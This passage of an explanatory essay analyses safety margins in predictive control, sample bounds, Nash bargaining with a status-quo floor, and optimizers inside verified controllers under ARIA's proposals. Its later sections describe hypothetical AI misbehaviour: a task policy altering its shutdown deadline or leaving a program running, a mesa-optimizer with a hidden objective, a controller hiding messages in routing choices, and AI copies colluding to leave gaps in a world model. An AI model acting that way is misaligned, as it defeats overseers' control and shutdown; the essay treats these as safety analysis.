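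margin = Φ⁻¹(1 − ε) × 0.1

Φ⁻¹(1 − ε) is the number of standard deviations that a Gaussian variable exceeds with probability ε. It is 2.33 for 1% and 3.09 for 0.1%, so the margins are 0.233 and 0.309 metres. Cutting the risk to a tenth therefore reduces the usable tank by less than 8 centimetres. The reduction is this small because the Gaussian distribution makes large disturbances extremely rare.

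*Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control using Indirect Feedback* (Hewing, Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) also gives a margin for engineers who know only the mean and variance. It comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for every distribution. If the allowed chance of violation is 1%, the margin is 10 standard deviations, or the whole metre, so the controller could plan only for the target level itself.

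Distributionally robust control is a compromise between these two. The engineer estimates a distribution from data and protects against every distribution close to it. Together, these distributions form a credal set. Closeness is often measured by Wasserstein distance, the smallest average shift in the disturbances that turns one distribution into the other. The margin can then cover the average of the worst 1% of disturbances, called conditional value at risk. For the Gaussian tank, that average is 0.267 metres. If the true distribution may differ by an average of 1 millimetre, the worst case puts the whole shift in the worst 1% of hours and increases the disturbance in each by 10 centimetres. The margin becomes 0.367 metres.

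| What the engineer assumes about w | Margin | Highest planned level |
|---|---|---|
| Never more than 0.2 m | 0.2 m | 0.8 m |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 0.1 m, ε = 1% | 0.233 m | 0.767 m |
| Within 1 mm of that Gaussian on average, ε = 1% | 0.367 m | 0.633 m |
| Only the mean and variance, ε = 1% | 1 m | 0 m |

All four rows can use the same optimizer. They differ in how much the engineer claims to know, and each weaker claim leaves less of the tank usable.

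A distributionally robust controller can still fail if its estimate of the disturbance distribution is too far off. *Data-driven Koopman MPC using Mixed Stochastic-Deterministic Tubes* (2025) guarantees recursive feasibility only with a stated probability, because the true distribution may lie outside the set the controller protects against and the data may understate the range of disturbances. *Learning-based Rigid Tube Model Predictive Control* (2023) estimates the disturbance bound from measurements, and it too guarantees only that the next planning problem will probably have a solution.

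Unbounded noise also complicates the proof of recursive feasibility, since a rare, large disturbance can push the system to a state from which no plan meets the limits. Hewing and colleagues solve this by applying the tightened limits to the imaginary system, which has no disturbances and so always has a plan that meets them. The measured state affects only the cost that the optimizer minimizes. Their guarantee covers the violation probabilities calculated at the start, so after several unlucky hours, the risk in the next hour can be much higher than 1%.

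Their limit also applies to each step separately, so risks add up over time, as they do with a shield that checks single actions. Allowing a risk of only 0.001% an hour would keep the total over 1,000 hours below 1%, but it would raise the Gaussian margin to 0.426 metres.

### The price of optimizing against samples

If engineers can't write down a distribution, they may still be able to sample from it, using past records or a simulator. In the scenario approach, the optimizer searches for the design with the best objective value among those that meet the limits in every sampled scenario. A scenario can be a whole sequence of disturbances, such as a day of inflows, so it can reflect the tendency of wet hours to follow one another.

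If a developer fixes a controller before drawing any samples, and its true violation probability is above ε, the chance that it gets through N independent samples without a violation is less than (1 − ε)^N. For ε = 1%, this bound falls below one in a million at 1,375 samples. Observing no violations in 1,375 samples therefore supports the 1% limit with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶.

The calculation no longer works if the optimizer has seen the samples, because it may have found a design that happens to suit them. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) gives a sufficient number for designs with d adjustable variables, where β is the accepted chance of being misled:

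N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d)

With 10 variables, ε = 1% and β = 10⁻⁶, this comes to about 4,764 samples, roughly three and a half times as many as for the fixed controller. Some of the difference comes from using a simple formula. The sharper bound in *Inner approximations of stochastic programs for data-driven stochastic barrier function design* (2023) gives about 3,260.

The number of variables matters because an optimizer keeps improving a design until the constraints from the samples prevent further improvement. *A Posteriori Probabilistic Bounds of Convex Scenario Programs with Validation Tests* (2019) defines a support constraint as one whose removal would change the best design. A convex problem with 10 variables has at most 10 of these, and removing all the other samples would leave the design unchanged. The design has no slack at a support constraint, so a slightly worse disturbance in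 the same direction would break the limit.

Both formulas require a convex problem, in which if two designs can handle a disturbance, any blend of them can too. Neural networks don't meet this condition. *On sample average approximation for two-stage stochastic programs without relatively complete recourse* (2019) gives a bound that doesn't require convexity, for choosing from a finite list of designs. The number of samples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of unsafe designs on the list.

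| What the developer tests (ε = 1%, β = 10⁻⁶) | Samples that suffice |
|---|---|
| One controller, fixed in advance | 1,375 |
| Any choice from 1,000 candidates | 2,073 |
| Any choice from a billion candidates | 3,454 |
| A convex design with 10 variables | 4,764 |
| Any network with a million 32-bit parameters | About 2.2 billion |

The second row applies to the 1,000 grid policies from the earlier example. If a developer samples 2,073 real days and keeps only the policies with no violation on any of them, every remaining policy almost certainly has a real violation probability below 1%. The developer can then safely pick the highest scorer. But 2,073 days is more than five and a half years, and each policy would need its own trial of each day. If the developer instead uses a simulator in which overloaded lines stay cool, the five exploiting policies will pass no matter how many days are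 sampled.

For a large network, it takes far fewer resources to finish training, freeze the network and test it once on 1,375 new samples. If the network fails and the developer retrains and tests again, the developer is choosing among candidates and has to count every attempt.

Extra samples can also make the controller too cautious. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) points out that as the number of samples grows, the real violation probability falls towards zero, far below the limit the engineer was willing to accept.

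These sample counts matter for ARIA because its revised 2024 thesis allowed methods short of proof. In it, Dalrymple describes one possible "certificate" that records a randomized calculation. A checker confirms that the record is valid and that the random numbers match a public source, so an AI can't keep only the samples that suit it. The number of samples needed would still depend on whether the AI submits its controller before the source publishes the numbers. If it does, the count for a fixed controller applies, which is about 138,000 simulated runs at the limit of 1 in 10,000 in ARIA's sample specification. If the AI can instead adjust 10 variables after seeing the numbers, the simple formula gives about 476,000, assuming a convex problem. Simulated runs take little enough compute for either count to be practical, but they test the controller only against the world model.

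### A lecture hall in Lausanne

Shi, Salzmann and Jones (2024), in *Disturbance-Adaptive Data-Driven Predictive Control*, tested a predictive controller in an occupied 200-seat campus hall with a heat pump. The controller planned six hours ahead, replanned every 15 minutes and minimized electricity use. The temperature had to stay between 21 and 25 °C, except for an agreed share of the time.

The controller kept a running balance and used it to adjust its margin. With a 5% target, each comfortable step added 0.005 and each violation subtracted 0.095, so 19 comfortable steps offset one violation. The controller widened the margin when the balance was low and narrowed it when the balance was high. If the balance ran out, the building's ordinary thermostat would take over as a backup. The long-run guarantee doesn't require knowing how the disturbances are distributed, but it does require a backup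 that can keep violations below the target.

| Controller | Time outside the comfort range | Average electricity use per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary thermostat | 0% | 2.10 kWh |
| Predictive, 5% target | 5.00% | 1.67 kWh |
| Predictive, 10% target | 8.33% | 1.59 kWh |

The 5% version used 20.5% less electricity than the thermostat. Each row covers only four to six days, which Shi and colleagues chose for their similar weather. The thermostat's days had slightly less sun, which should have made cooling easier, so the comparison probably doesn't overstate the new controller's savings.

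The margin's effect is clearer in their simulations of three other buildings. Without a margin, the temperature fell below the limit 18% to 21% of the time. To save on heating, the optimizer kept the rooms as close to the minimum as its model allowed, so small prediction errors could cause a violation. Adding a margin with a 5% violation target, without changing the optimizer's objective, reduced violations to between 4.2% and 4.8% of the time and raised energy use by only 2.8% to 3.7%.

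The controller counted how often it broke the temperature limit but ignored the size of each violation. At the same 5% target, the total shortfall in temperature was about 30 times as large in one simulated building as in another. In a lecture hall, this means some people are uncomfortably cold. For a power grid, a limit on the long-run frequency of failures would be a poor specification, because it counts a flicker and a week-long blackout as one violation each.

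### How far the precedent goes

This practice is a good precedent for restricting what a controller may do and then maximizing within the restriction, but it offers little support for satisficing. When engineers doubt their model, they widen the margin or collect more samples. A developer could similarly allow for model error by verifying against a limit stricter than ε. Engineers also have good reason to keep the optimizer, since it produced the savings in the lecture hall.

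However, maximizing is unusually safe in the tank example because the gap between the real level and the planned one is always the last disturbance, whichever plan the controller chooses. An optimizer therefore can't favor plans with larger errors, just as it couldn't favor policies with worse storms in the grid example, where the storms hit all 1,000 policies equally. *From Data to Predictive Control* also relies on its random errors being independent of the plan.

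The overloaded lines are a different case, because the model is accurate until a controller overloads a line. Unless the limits or the disturbance bound account for overloads, the optimal plan inside the tube may score well because it enters states where the bound is false.

Engineers can often check a disturbance bound. A voltage error, for example, has a unit and a physical cause, and engineers can reproduce it thousands of times on a test bench. Shi and colleagues needed only ten days of data from the hall for each mode of the heat pump. Dalrymple wanted early applications with similar advantages, such as solid scientific understanding, adequate measurements and little sensitivity to small differences in initial conditions. He warned that in areas such as crime and social outcomes, even a fully transparent model can contain bias in its parameters and structure "in hard-to-notice ways".

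The lecture hall controller could treat people mainly as a source of heat, but institutions are harder to model as noise. A developer can't get 1,375 independent samples of how an electricity market responds to a new controller, because there is only one market and it will have changed after the first trial. People also respond to the plan itself. If a controller cuts the price of electricity at seven every evening, households will learn to use more at that time, and the disturbance will be larger than the one engineers measured before the price cut.

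## Bargaining with the status quo as a floor

So far, task success has been a single score, but a controller that runs a national grid affects households, factories and power companies that want different things. A policy can pass every safety check and still double one town's electricity bills. The Open Agency Architecture leaves the choice among policies to a bargaining solver. A status-quo floor would protect people who might lose from the solver's choice, by requiring that each stakeholder's expected outcome be at least as good as it would be without the deployment.

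### Where the status quo enters

In davidad's 2022 post, the solver has to choose a Pareto-optimal policy, but no formula determines which one. The status quo appears only in the reports that stakeholders read before they vote on deployment. They decide by weighted majority, or by another rule that a weighted majority prefers. The status quo isn't a floor, because a majority can approve a policy that leaves the minority worse off than before.

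In a May 2023 roadmap for a prototype, Turan, Collins and colleagues, including davidad, were more specific and favoured automated Nash bargaining. This method requires a disagreement point (what each party gets if there is no deal). davidad had already written code for bargaining between two parties, but its disagreement point was Random Dictator rather than the status quo. Random Dictator is a lottery whose winner chooses the outcome alone.

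He came closest to proposing a floor in an answer that Kolly and Segerie published, where he argued that decision-makers would be more willing to join a coalition if the result would be "better for everyone than the status quo". He was giving a reason to join, and the post's roadmap still lists the bargaining mechanism as something to flesh out. Making the status quo the disagreement point would turn this aim into a formal rule.

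### The Nash solution

The mathematician John Nash proposed his solution in 1950. With two stakeholders, where u₁ and u₂ are the values of a policy to each of them and f₁ and f₂ are their floors, the rule is:

choose π to maximize (u₁(π) − f₁) × (u₂(π) − f₂), where neither gain may be negative

Suppose factories and households each value the status quo at 2, and four policies have passed verification.

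| Policy | Value to factories | Value to households | Gains over the floor | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 | 8 and 1 | 8 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 4 and 4 | 16 |
| C | 4 | 4.5 | 2 and 2.5 | 5 |
| D | 12 | 1 | 10 and −1 | Excluded |

B wins because multiplying the gains favours policies that benefit both sides. The floor excludes D, which would leave households worse off than they are now. Pareto-optimality alone would allow D, since no other policy is as good for factories. The choice of units doesn't affect the result. If factories doubled all the values they reported, every product would double and B would still win.

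Turan and colleagues also allow the solver to choose a lottery. The solver first lists the Pareto-optimal options, then finds the probabilities that maximize the product of the expected gains. In this example, the best lottery picks A one time in six and B otherwise, for a product of 16.3. With a lottery, the floor applies only to the average outcome, so a lottery could include D if households did well enough from the other outcomes.

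The disagreement point can matter more than the formula. Under Random Dictator, factories would choose D and households would choose B, so a fair draw gives factories an average value of 9 and households 3.5. With those values as the floor, the best lottery picks A 79% of the time. Factories do better because D hurts households more than B hurts factories.

### Ambition and error

The solver never chooses C, the modest option, because B is better for both sides. The floor limits how much anyone can lose, but not how large an intervention can be. If taking control of every battery in the country benefits everyone in the model, the solver will choose that over a smaller intervention that benefits everyone less.

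The solver can also exploit errors in the model. If the model puts A's value to households at 5 instead of 3, A's product rises to 8 × 3 = 24 and A wins. Households then get 3, which is above their floor but less than the 6 they would have had under B. If the model instead puts D's value to households at 4 instead of 1, D wins with 10 × 2 = 20, and households get 1, which is below their floor.

Requiring Pareto-optimality can make this worse. Suppose the five grid policies that overload power lines save so much money in the model that every stakeholder would prefer any of them to any of the other 995. None of the 995 is then Pareto-optimal, so the solver has to choose one of the five.

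A performance bar could help here too. Suppose we cap a policy's value to each side at 6. With the same error as before, A is worth 6 to factories and appears to be worth 5 to households, for a product of 4 × 3 = 12, so B wins. A large enough overestimate could make another policy tie with B, but not beat it, because B already reaches both caps.

Another option is to let stakeholders vote. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) adapts voting methods to choosing one policy for people with different reward functions. It treats the possible policies as points in a geometric shape and uses volumes within that shape to represent how people rank them. One method is approval voting, in which people vote for every option they find acceptable. If each side approves every policy worth at least 4 to it, B and C each get two votes, so a random tie-break would choose the modest option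 half the time. If the model overrates A's value to households as 5, A joins the tie and wins a third of the time, whereas the Nash solver would always choose A.

### Harm compared with doing nothing

ARIA's theses put a different kind of floor in the safety specification, where it applies before any bargaining. The sample formula in Dalrymple's first thesis, which has a limit of 1 in 10,000, compares what happens to each person under the controller with what would have happened if the controller had done nothing. The Nash floor is looser because it lets a stakeholder's gains in some futures offset losses in others.

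Suppose 1% of runs without the controller end in a harmful blackout, compared with 0.1% of runs with it. If the remaining blackouts affect only people who would have suffered one anyway, the controller's probability of causing harm is zero by this formula. But if those blackouts all happen in runs that would otherwise have gone well, the probability is 0.1%, ten times the limit. The verifier would then reject the controller even though it makes blackouts ten times rarer.

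The same thesis describes a weaker test, in which stakeholders would use the safety guarantees to ensure that benefits exceed risks in expectation. Policy D could pass that test because the factories' gain of 10 outweighs the households' loss of 1. The revised thesis drops this test from its description of the stakeholders' role.

A definition of harm has to consider what would otherwise have happened. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) shows that any definition based only on what actually happened violates basic intuitions in some cases. But comparing outcomes with and without the controller can also give odd results. Suppose the controller disconnects a street, and a minute later a tree falls where it would have cut the same line. Under ARIA's formula, the controller did no harm, because the residents would have lost power anyway.

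Dalrymple's revision refers readers to work by Joseph Halpern and others on quantifying harm. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, argue that none of the definitions philosophers had proposed can deal with the many known examples. The definition that Beckers and colleagues offer instead has two main conditions:

- The action, rather than some alternative, caused the person's outcome rather than a better one.
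- The outcome is worse than a default level.

Under the first condition, disconnecting the street can count as harm because the controller cut the power. Under the second, a missed benefit doesn't automatically count as harm. If the default is a household's present bill, a policy that cuts the bill by 10% doesn't harm that household, even if another policy would have cut it by 20%. On this account, if a controller keeps everyone at or above the default, there is no safety reason to look for a better policy.

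Dalrymple's revision also mentions a stricter standard, minimax weighted expected regret. This rule selects the policy with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best available policy, giving less weight to less plausible models. Doing nothing always satisfies the harm clause, but its regret could be very large.

### When the status quo is changing or dangerous

For a grid controller, doing nothing could mean sending no commands. The grid would then soon fail, so almost any harm the controller did would have happened anyway, and almost any controller would pass. A sensible specification would instead assume that human operators keep running the grid.

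That baseline becomes harder to define once the controller has been in use for years and the operators have left. The developer could keep comparing the controller with a future in which the operators had stayed, but predictions about that future become less reliable every year. It is easier to compare the controller with switching it off today, but this standard gets lower as people depend more on the controller.

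Dependence can also change the outcome of the bargaining. Suppose factories have their own generators and households don't, so after a few years the floor has moved from (2, 2) to (2, −2). A now wins with 8 × 5 = 40, against 32 for B and 30 for D, which the floor no longer excludes. Households get 3 instead of 6 because they would suffer more without a deal.

Stakeholders have a reason to exaggerate how well off they would be without the controller. If factories get their floor set to 5, A's product becomes 5 × 1 = 5 and B's becomes 1 × 4 = 4, so A wins and factories get 10 instead of 6. The floor should therefore come from an audited world model, and stakeholders shouldn't be able to set their own.

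A set of world models complicates the comparison further. Suppose households would get 5 in a mild year and 3 in a stormy one with a policy, and 4 and 1 without it. The policy's worst result, 3, is below the 4 they would have had in a mild year without it, but they gain in both kinds of year. A fair check compares the results with and without the policy within each model, much as ARIA's formula holds the unknowns fixed.

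The status quo may also be dangerous, as davidad believed when he proposed a system to end the acute risk period. His argument that everyone could gain depended on decision-makers believing that the race to build AI carries a real chance of existential catastrophe even for the winner. If everyone expects disaster, the floor is so low that it rules out very few deals. A government that thinks it can win safely has a higher floor and may refuse a deal that others would accept.

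The harm clause has a similar weakness, because it doesn't count disasters that would have happened anyway against the controller. davidad suggests a partial remedy in a footnote to the original post. For a fixed period after deployment, while the system builds planetary-scale infrastructure, the safety score would count only the effects of the system's own actions. After that, the score would cover the state of the world, regardless of who caused it. The comparison with inaction would then apply only temporarily, to allow for problems the system inherited.

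### Who sits at the table

Kolly and Segerie ask whether the stakeholders should be countries, religions, companies, generations or even people who don't exist yet, and how to represent and weigh them. davidad acknowledged that the proposal must say who gets the most bargaining power, and gave citizens' assemblies and elected representatives as examples.

The number of seats can change the Nash solution. If factories have three representatives with identical values and households have one, the product includes the factories' gain three times. A then scores 8 × 8 × 8 × 1 = 512 and B scores 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256, so A wins. Each seat also comes with a veto, so the owner of an old power station that would close under every new policy could block them all unless the others paid compensation. A status-quo floor therefore favours whoever does well under existing arrangements, whether or not those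 arrangements are fair.

The solver also needs people's preferences as numbers. Turan and colleagues suggest asking participants which features of a decision they care about, proposing a way to measure each one, and asking how much weight each should get. For fairness, the measure might be the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality. But the index also improves if the better-off lose money and nobody gains, so a strong search could satisfy the measure without giving people what they meant by fairness.

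ARIA made these problems a separate part of its programme. In October 2024, Dalrymple's team invited proposals for handling irreconcilable differences in stakeholders' goals and risk tolerance, including methods that find the bargaining solution without training too many policies. ARIA offered £3.4m for projects of up to 18 months, starting in March 2025, and would judge them by whether they influenced the design and use of its systems, for example through algorithms or through decision procedures that an organization could write into its bylaws.

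Dalrymple's programme chose six teams:

| Lead organization | Subject |
|---|---|
| University of Warwick | Combining people's safety preferences through social choice theory, the study of collective decisions |
| AI & Democracy Foundation | Public deliberation about AI specifications |
| Meaning Alignment Institute | Better formal models of society |
| Institute for Law & AI | AI that follows the law |
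| Centre for Future Generations | Governance of organizations that develop advanced AI |
| University of Birmingham | Checking safety without revealing private information |

The Warwick project is closest to the bargaining solver. Its members include Niclas Boehmer and Jobst Heitzig, who developed SatisfIA's non-maximizing planners. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) is about how society can exert control over AI and also uses social choice theory, though it may not be a product of the ARIA grant. The Birmingham project could help stakeholders who distrust one another, because each could check that a policy meets the agreed limits without seeing the others' confidential data.

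The bargaining problem was still open more than a year after the projects were due to start. Ammann's May 2026 version of Dalrymple's thesis lists combining preferences among its main concerns, including cases where people's preferences and attitudes to risk are only partly known. The first grants were due to end by about September 2026. ARIA set aside another £1m to evaluate the social effects of its systems and expected to invite proposals around the end of the year.

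## Optimizers inside and behind a verified controller

A performance threshold or random selection limits how hard a developer searches for a controller. Neither limits how the chosen controller reaches its goal, and delegating a goal to a stronger optimizer is often an easy way to reach it.

### Satisficers that build maximizers

In a short post in 2011, the researcher Stuart Armstrong argued that a satisficer has reason to turn itself into a maximizer. His argument has four premises:

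1. A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected score reaches its bar.
2. One possible plan is to become, or to build, an agent that maximizes the same score.
3. Unless others penalize it for being a maximizer, that agent would score at least as well on average as the satisficer could by any plan of its own.
4. Building the agent is easier than working out a detailed plan.

If building the agent takes few resources, the first three premises imply that doing so meets the satisficer's threshold whenever any other plan does. But they show only that a satisficer may build a maximizer, since a modest plan that meets the threshold is just as acceptable. The danger therefore depends on the fourth premise.

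Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 grid policies meet the threshold, including the five that overload power lines. Now add the option of running an optimizer over all 1,000 policies and using the one it recommends, which is always one of the five. If the satisficer tries the 201 options in random order, its chance of ending up with one of the five rises only from 2.5% to 3%. If it tries the easiest option first, the chance may be 100%, because a controller that can run code needs only a few lines to call an optimization library, while writing a schedule for every power station takes thousands of numbers.

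A controller whose only outputs are power levels can't build anything, so the second premise fails for it. The premise does hold for the top-level policy in the Open Agency Architecture, whose main job is to commission other policies. Of the four satisficing designs, the one that aims for an exact target is least vulnerable to the argument, because a maximizer of the same score would overshoot the target.

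### Optimizers that training produces

A controller can also contain an optimizer that nobody asked for. Evan Hubinger and colleagues analysed this possibility in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call the learning algorithm the base optimizer, and a trained network that runs an optimization algorithm of its own a mesa-optimizer. The argument goes roughly like this:

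1. A learning algorithm searches through a network's possible parameters for ones that score well.
2. Some parameters make the network do its own search, for example by comparing plans according to their predicted results.
3. On varied tasks, such a network can outperform one that has learned a fixed response to each situation, so training may select it.
4. Training rewards behaviour, and many different internal objectives can produce the same behaviour during training.
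5. The network may therefore pursue an objective that departs from the developer's in situations that training didn't cover.

This doesn't happen to every network. An image classifier is a product of optimization but generally doesn't optimize anything itself. When it does happen, the base optimizer's safety properties, such as a performance bar, may not carry over to the network. Suppose a developer stops training a grid controller once it prevents blackouts on 98% of days. The controller may have learned to maximize reserve power, which also prevented blackouts during training. It would then keep adding reserves in deployment, because the bar determined when training stopped but didn't limit the objective the network learned.

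A low bar might still help if it let training settle on a network too simple to plan.

### How much a modest bar lets a controller ignore

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, provide a partial test of this hope. They study agents that can pursue many different goals, each with up to n sub-goals to complete in order. The agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, so 1 − δ works like a performance bar. If P is the probability that an action leads from one given state to another, anyone who can query the agent can work out P with an error of at most:

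√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The queries are either-or goals. Suppose a switch on a power line closes with an unknown probability. The agent can aim for at most k successes in the next 100 attempts or for more than k, and its first action commits it to one or the other. A competent agent picks the more likely result. The value of k at which the agent's choice changes reveals how reliable the switch is.

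Lowering the bar makes surprisingly little difference. For a transition with a probability of 50% and goals with 101 sub-goals, cutting the bar from 90% to 10% of the best possible success rate raises the maximum error from 7.5 to 22 percentage points, and goals about nine times as long would cancel that increase. Plan length matters more, because an agent that pursues only the immediate result of its next action need not have learned any of these probabilities. This supports short horizons more than satisficing, although a policy that runs for one minute may still take hundreds of steps.

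Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error.

Randomizing doesn't remove the need for a model either. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and to agents that can't observe the whole state. The proof requires δ to be below one half, because an agent that only had to reach half the best possible success rate could toss a fair coin for every either-or goal and reveal nothing.

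These theorems show that a policy encodes a model, but not that it plans with the model, so they don't prove that it contains a mesa-optimizer. They also assume an agent with many goals, and a controller that only balances one grid may need to encode much less. The encoded model can be inaccurate about rare events. If a failure has a probability of 1 in 10,000, the bar is 90% and the goals have 101 sub-goals, the model's error can be 15 times that probability. A controller could therefore model the grid well enough to plan without modeling the rare failures that the safety specification is meant to prevent.

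### What the certificate covers

Dalrymple argues that a model checker can rule out a learned optimizer's bad behaviour, whatever its internal cause. The bound ψ(π, m) ≤ ε covers every trajectory that model m allows. A mesa-optimizer might behave well in every test and misbehave only after a rare signal, but a sound verifier accounts for that signal if the model includes it. The bound also covers the actions of the maximizer in Armstrong's argument if the world model includes the computers on which the controller could build it.

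This is a good answer within the model and a clear advantage over testing, but it doesn't cover harm through variables that the model omits. For example, a grid controller might often have two ways to route power that are equally good in the model. If it made 100 such choices a day, the pattern could carry 100 bits, or about a dozen characters of text, to any system that can decode it. The certificate would be valid whatever the message was. Only a controller with a hidden objective, such as a mesa-optimizer, could have a use for this freedom.

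A controller can deliberately exploit an omitted variable only if it has information about that variable. Dalrymple's original design restricts the policy search to what the world model contains, but Kolly and Segerie explain that pretrained language models would supply the ideas used to initialize the policy network. ARIA's later gatekeeper would turn a copy of a frontier model into the controller. Such a controller could start out with information about operators, markets and computer networks that its world model leaves out.

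### Task policies with a deadline

In the Open Agency Architecture, the top-level policy writes a reward specification for each task, such as writing code, moving a robot arm or talking to a patient. It uses the specification to train a narrow policy in simulators that run small parts of the world model at higher resolution. Kolly and Segerie expect the top-level policy to work "almost like an AGI", although it may not need its own sensors, because it mainly receives reports on whether its goals were achieved.

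Each narrow policy gets negative reward after its deadline. The plan's supporters call this a shutdown timer rather than a shutdown button because it doesn't let people stop the policy early.

Suppose a task policy has 60 minutes to charge a district's batteries. It earns 1 point for each minute of charging and loses 2 points for each minute it is still running after the deadline. Shutting down takes 3 minutes, during which it can't charge anything.

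- If it starts to shut down at minute 57, it scores 57.
- If it starts at minute 60, it scores 60 − 6 = 54.
- If it never shuts down, its score falls by 2 points a minute indefinitely.

Stopping on time is best for any penalty above 1 point a minute. With a smaller penalty, the policy would stop 3 minutes late.

The result changes if the policy can alter its own deadline. Suppose it can spend 10 minutes trying to move the deadline from minute 60 to minute 300. If the attempt fails, the policy shuts down on time with 47 points. If it succeeds, the policy gains another 240 minutes of charging and ends with 287 points. The attempt is worthwhile if it has more than a 10/240, or about 4.2%, chance of success. A larger penalty for lateness wouldn't prevent it, because the policy is never late by the clock that determines its reward. The developer has to prevent the policy from changing that clock.

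A policy can also stop on time and leave something running because, as in Armstrong's argument, a limit on one agent doesn't automatically limit what it builds. Suppose the policy spends 5 minutes writing a program that doubles the charging rate, then earns 104 points in the remaining 52 minutes before it shuts down. Deleting the program would take 2 minutes and reduce its score by 4 points, so the policy leaves the program in place unless the definition of shutdown includes everything the policy started.

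Short deadlines don't prevent long plans either. In the example, the top-level policy lasts a week and each narrow policy lasts a minute, so the top-level policy could run 10,080 narrow policies in a row, none of which needs information about the overall plan. The risks also add up, so if each narrow policy has a 1 in a million chance of a violation, the risk for the week can reach about 1%. Keeping the weekly risk below 1 in 10,000, the limit in ARIA's sample specification, would require a risk below about 1 in 100 million for each narrow policy.

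### Combining guarantees for the parts

Verifying a complicated task in parts can succeed where verifying it as a whole fails. In *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023), Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues trained a simulated agent to cross a floor plan of nine rooms without touching the walls. The system's state was only a two-dimensional position, with random noise added to every move. A single network trained for the whole trip occasionally steered the agent into a wall, and the verification method couldn't guarantee any success rate for it. The team's algorithm divided the trip into tasks between rooms and trained a network and a certificate for each.

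The certificate assigns every position a danger value. The value is at most 1 at the start and at least λ at a wall, and the verifier checks that it falls on average at every step until the agent reaches its target. A value that starts at 1 and tends to fall has at most a 1/λ chance of climbing to λ, so with λ = 100 the agent arrives safely at least 99% of the time. Žikelić and colleagues improved this bound by counting the minimum number of steps such a climb would take, which raises the guarantee to 99.87% in their example.

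The guarantees for the actual networks were much weaker, ranging from 57.7% to 75.1% per task. The successful route used three networks with guarantees of 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%, which multiply to about 33%. The real success rate was probably much higher, since none of the plotted runs reached a wall. But for three parts to meet a limit of 1 in 10,000 together, each would need a guarantee of about 99.997%.

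Verification also took too long for policies that are used for only a minute. Žikelić and colleagues allowed up to four hours to train and verify each part. A top-level policy that worked this way would need either a library of verified policies to reuse or much faster verifiers.

Parts that run at the same time need a different rule, because each affects the others. In assume-guarantee reasoning, each part has an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs. Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, developed a general mathematical theory of this method with ARIA funding. For each part, the verifier checks two things:

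- If the part is in a safe state and its input meets the assumption, its next state is also safe.
- Whenever the part is in a safe state, its output meets the guarantee.

The whole system is then safe if the parts' guarantees, together with an assumption about the outside world, imply every part's assumption. Suppose two charging policies share a 100-megawatt line. Each is guaranteed to draw at most 45 megawatts while the voltage is normal, and the voltage stays normal while their total draw is at most 100 megawatts. If both start in a safe state, they stay safe at every later step.

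Capucci and Myers also cover systems that should settle back to a stable state after a disturbance. Connecting such systems can weaken their tendency to settle. These losses add up, and the combined system is stable only if some of that tendency remains. The paper works through two systems in sequence but leaves practical software to future work.

Researchers have only started to use this approach for learned controllers. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) combines a proof about a neural network with a proof about the system around it, and reports only one earlier attempt. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a similar division for perception and planning, in which a perception component might guarantee a maximum error in its estimates.

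These methods suit delegation because a developer can verify the top-level policy against a guarantee before the task policies exist, and a task policy can contain any optimizer as long as the policy meets that guarantee. But the parts may interact in ways that the model omits. If household heat pumps draw another 20 megawatts from the same line, the total can reach 110 megawatts even though both charging policies keep to their limits.

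### Optimizers that write the model, the policy and the proof

The strongest optimizers in these proposals may be outside the controller. Dalrymple expected the policy search to be the part of his plan that needed ingenuity at much faster than human speed. He accepted that this component might contain "enough AGI" to be dangerous on its own, and relied on the formal specification and model checking to direct it. A performance threshold can end the search earlier without making the search system any less capable.

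The reader who hoped for milder optimization noted that anything able to find such a policy also puts adversarial pressure on the theorem. A powerful search will find whatever makes the theorem provable, including a mistake in how people stated it.

Part of Dalrymple's reply is to use algorithms, such as branch and bound, in which AI advice affects speed but not correctness. Suppose a checker has to prove that a policy keeps a power line within its limit for any demand between 0 and 100 megawatts. It calculates a rough upper bound on the line's load over the whole range. If the bound exceeds the limit, the checker divides the range into smaller pieces and calculates a bound for each. An AI can suggest where to divide the range, which may save hours if the suggestion is good and waste time if it is bad. Either way, the checker accepts the policy only when the bound for every piece is low enough.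 Dalrymple also thought that helping with these calculations would give AIs little opportunity to coordinate or gain power.

This is convincing for the proof search but not for the other jobs that AI does in these proposals.

| What the AI supplies | What a bad or hostile contribution can do | Does the reply cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions to the checker | Delay or prevent a proof | Yes |
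| A proof or certificate | Nothing, if the checker is sound | Yes |
| A policy | Exploit a gap in the model or specification | Only where both are right |
| The world model | Omit a hazard | No |
| The specification | Permit a harm | No |

The last two depend on human review, and AI-written specifications for ordinary code are already often too weak. The risk is greater if one AI system does several of these jobs, as with the copies of a frontier model in ARIA's gatekeeper. One copy could leave a gap in the world model for another to exploit. Dalrymple thought careful design and large groups of AIs could make such collusion very unlikely. However, he expected collusion to become almost certain in an unconstrained debate between two AIs as they became more capable.

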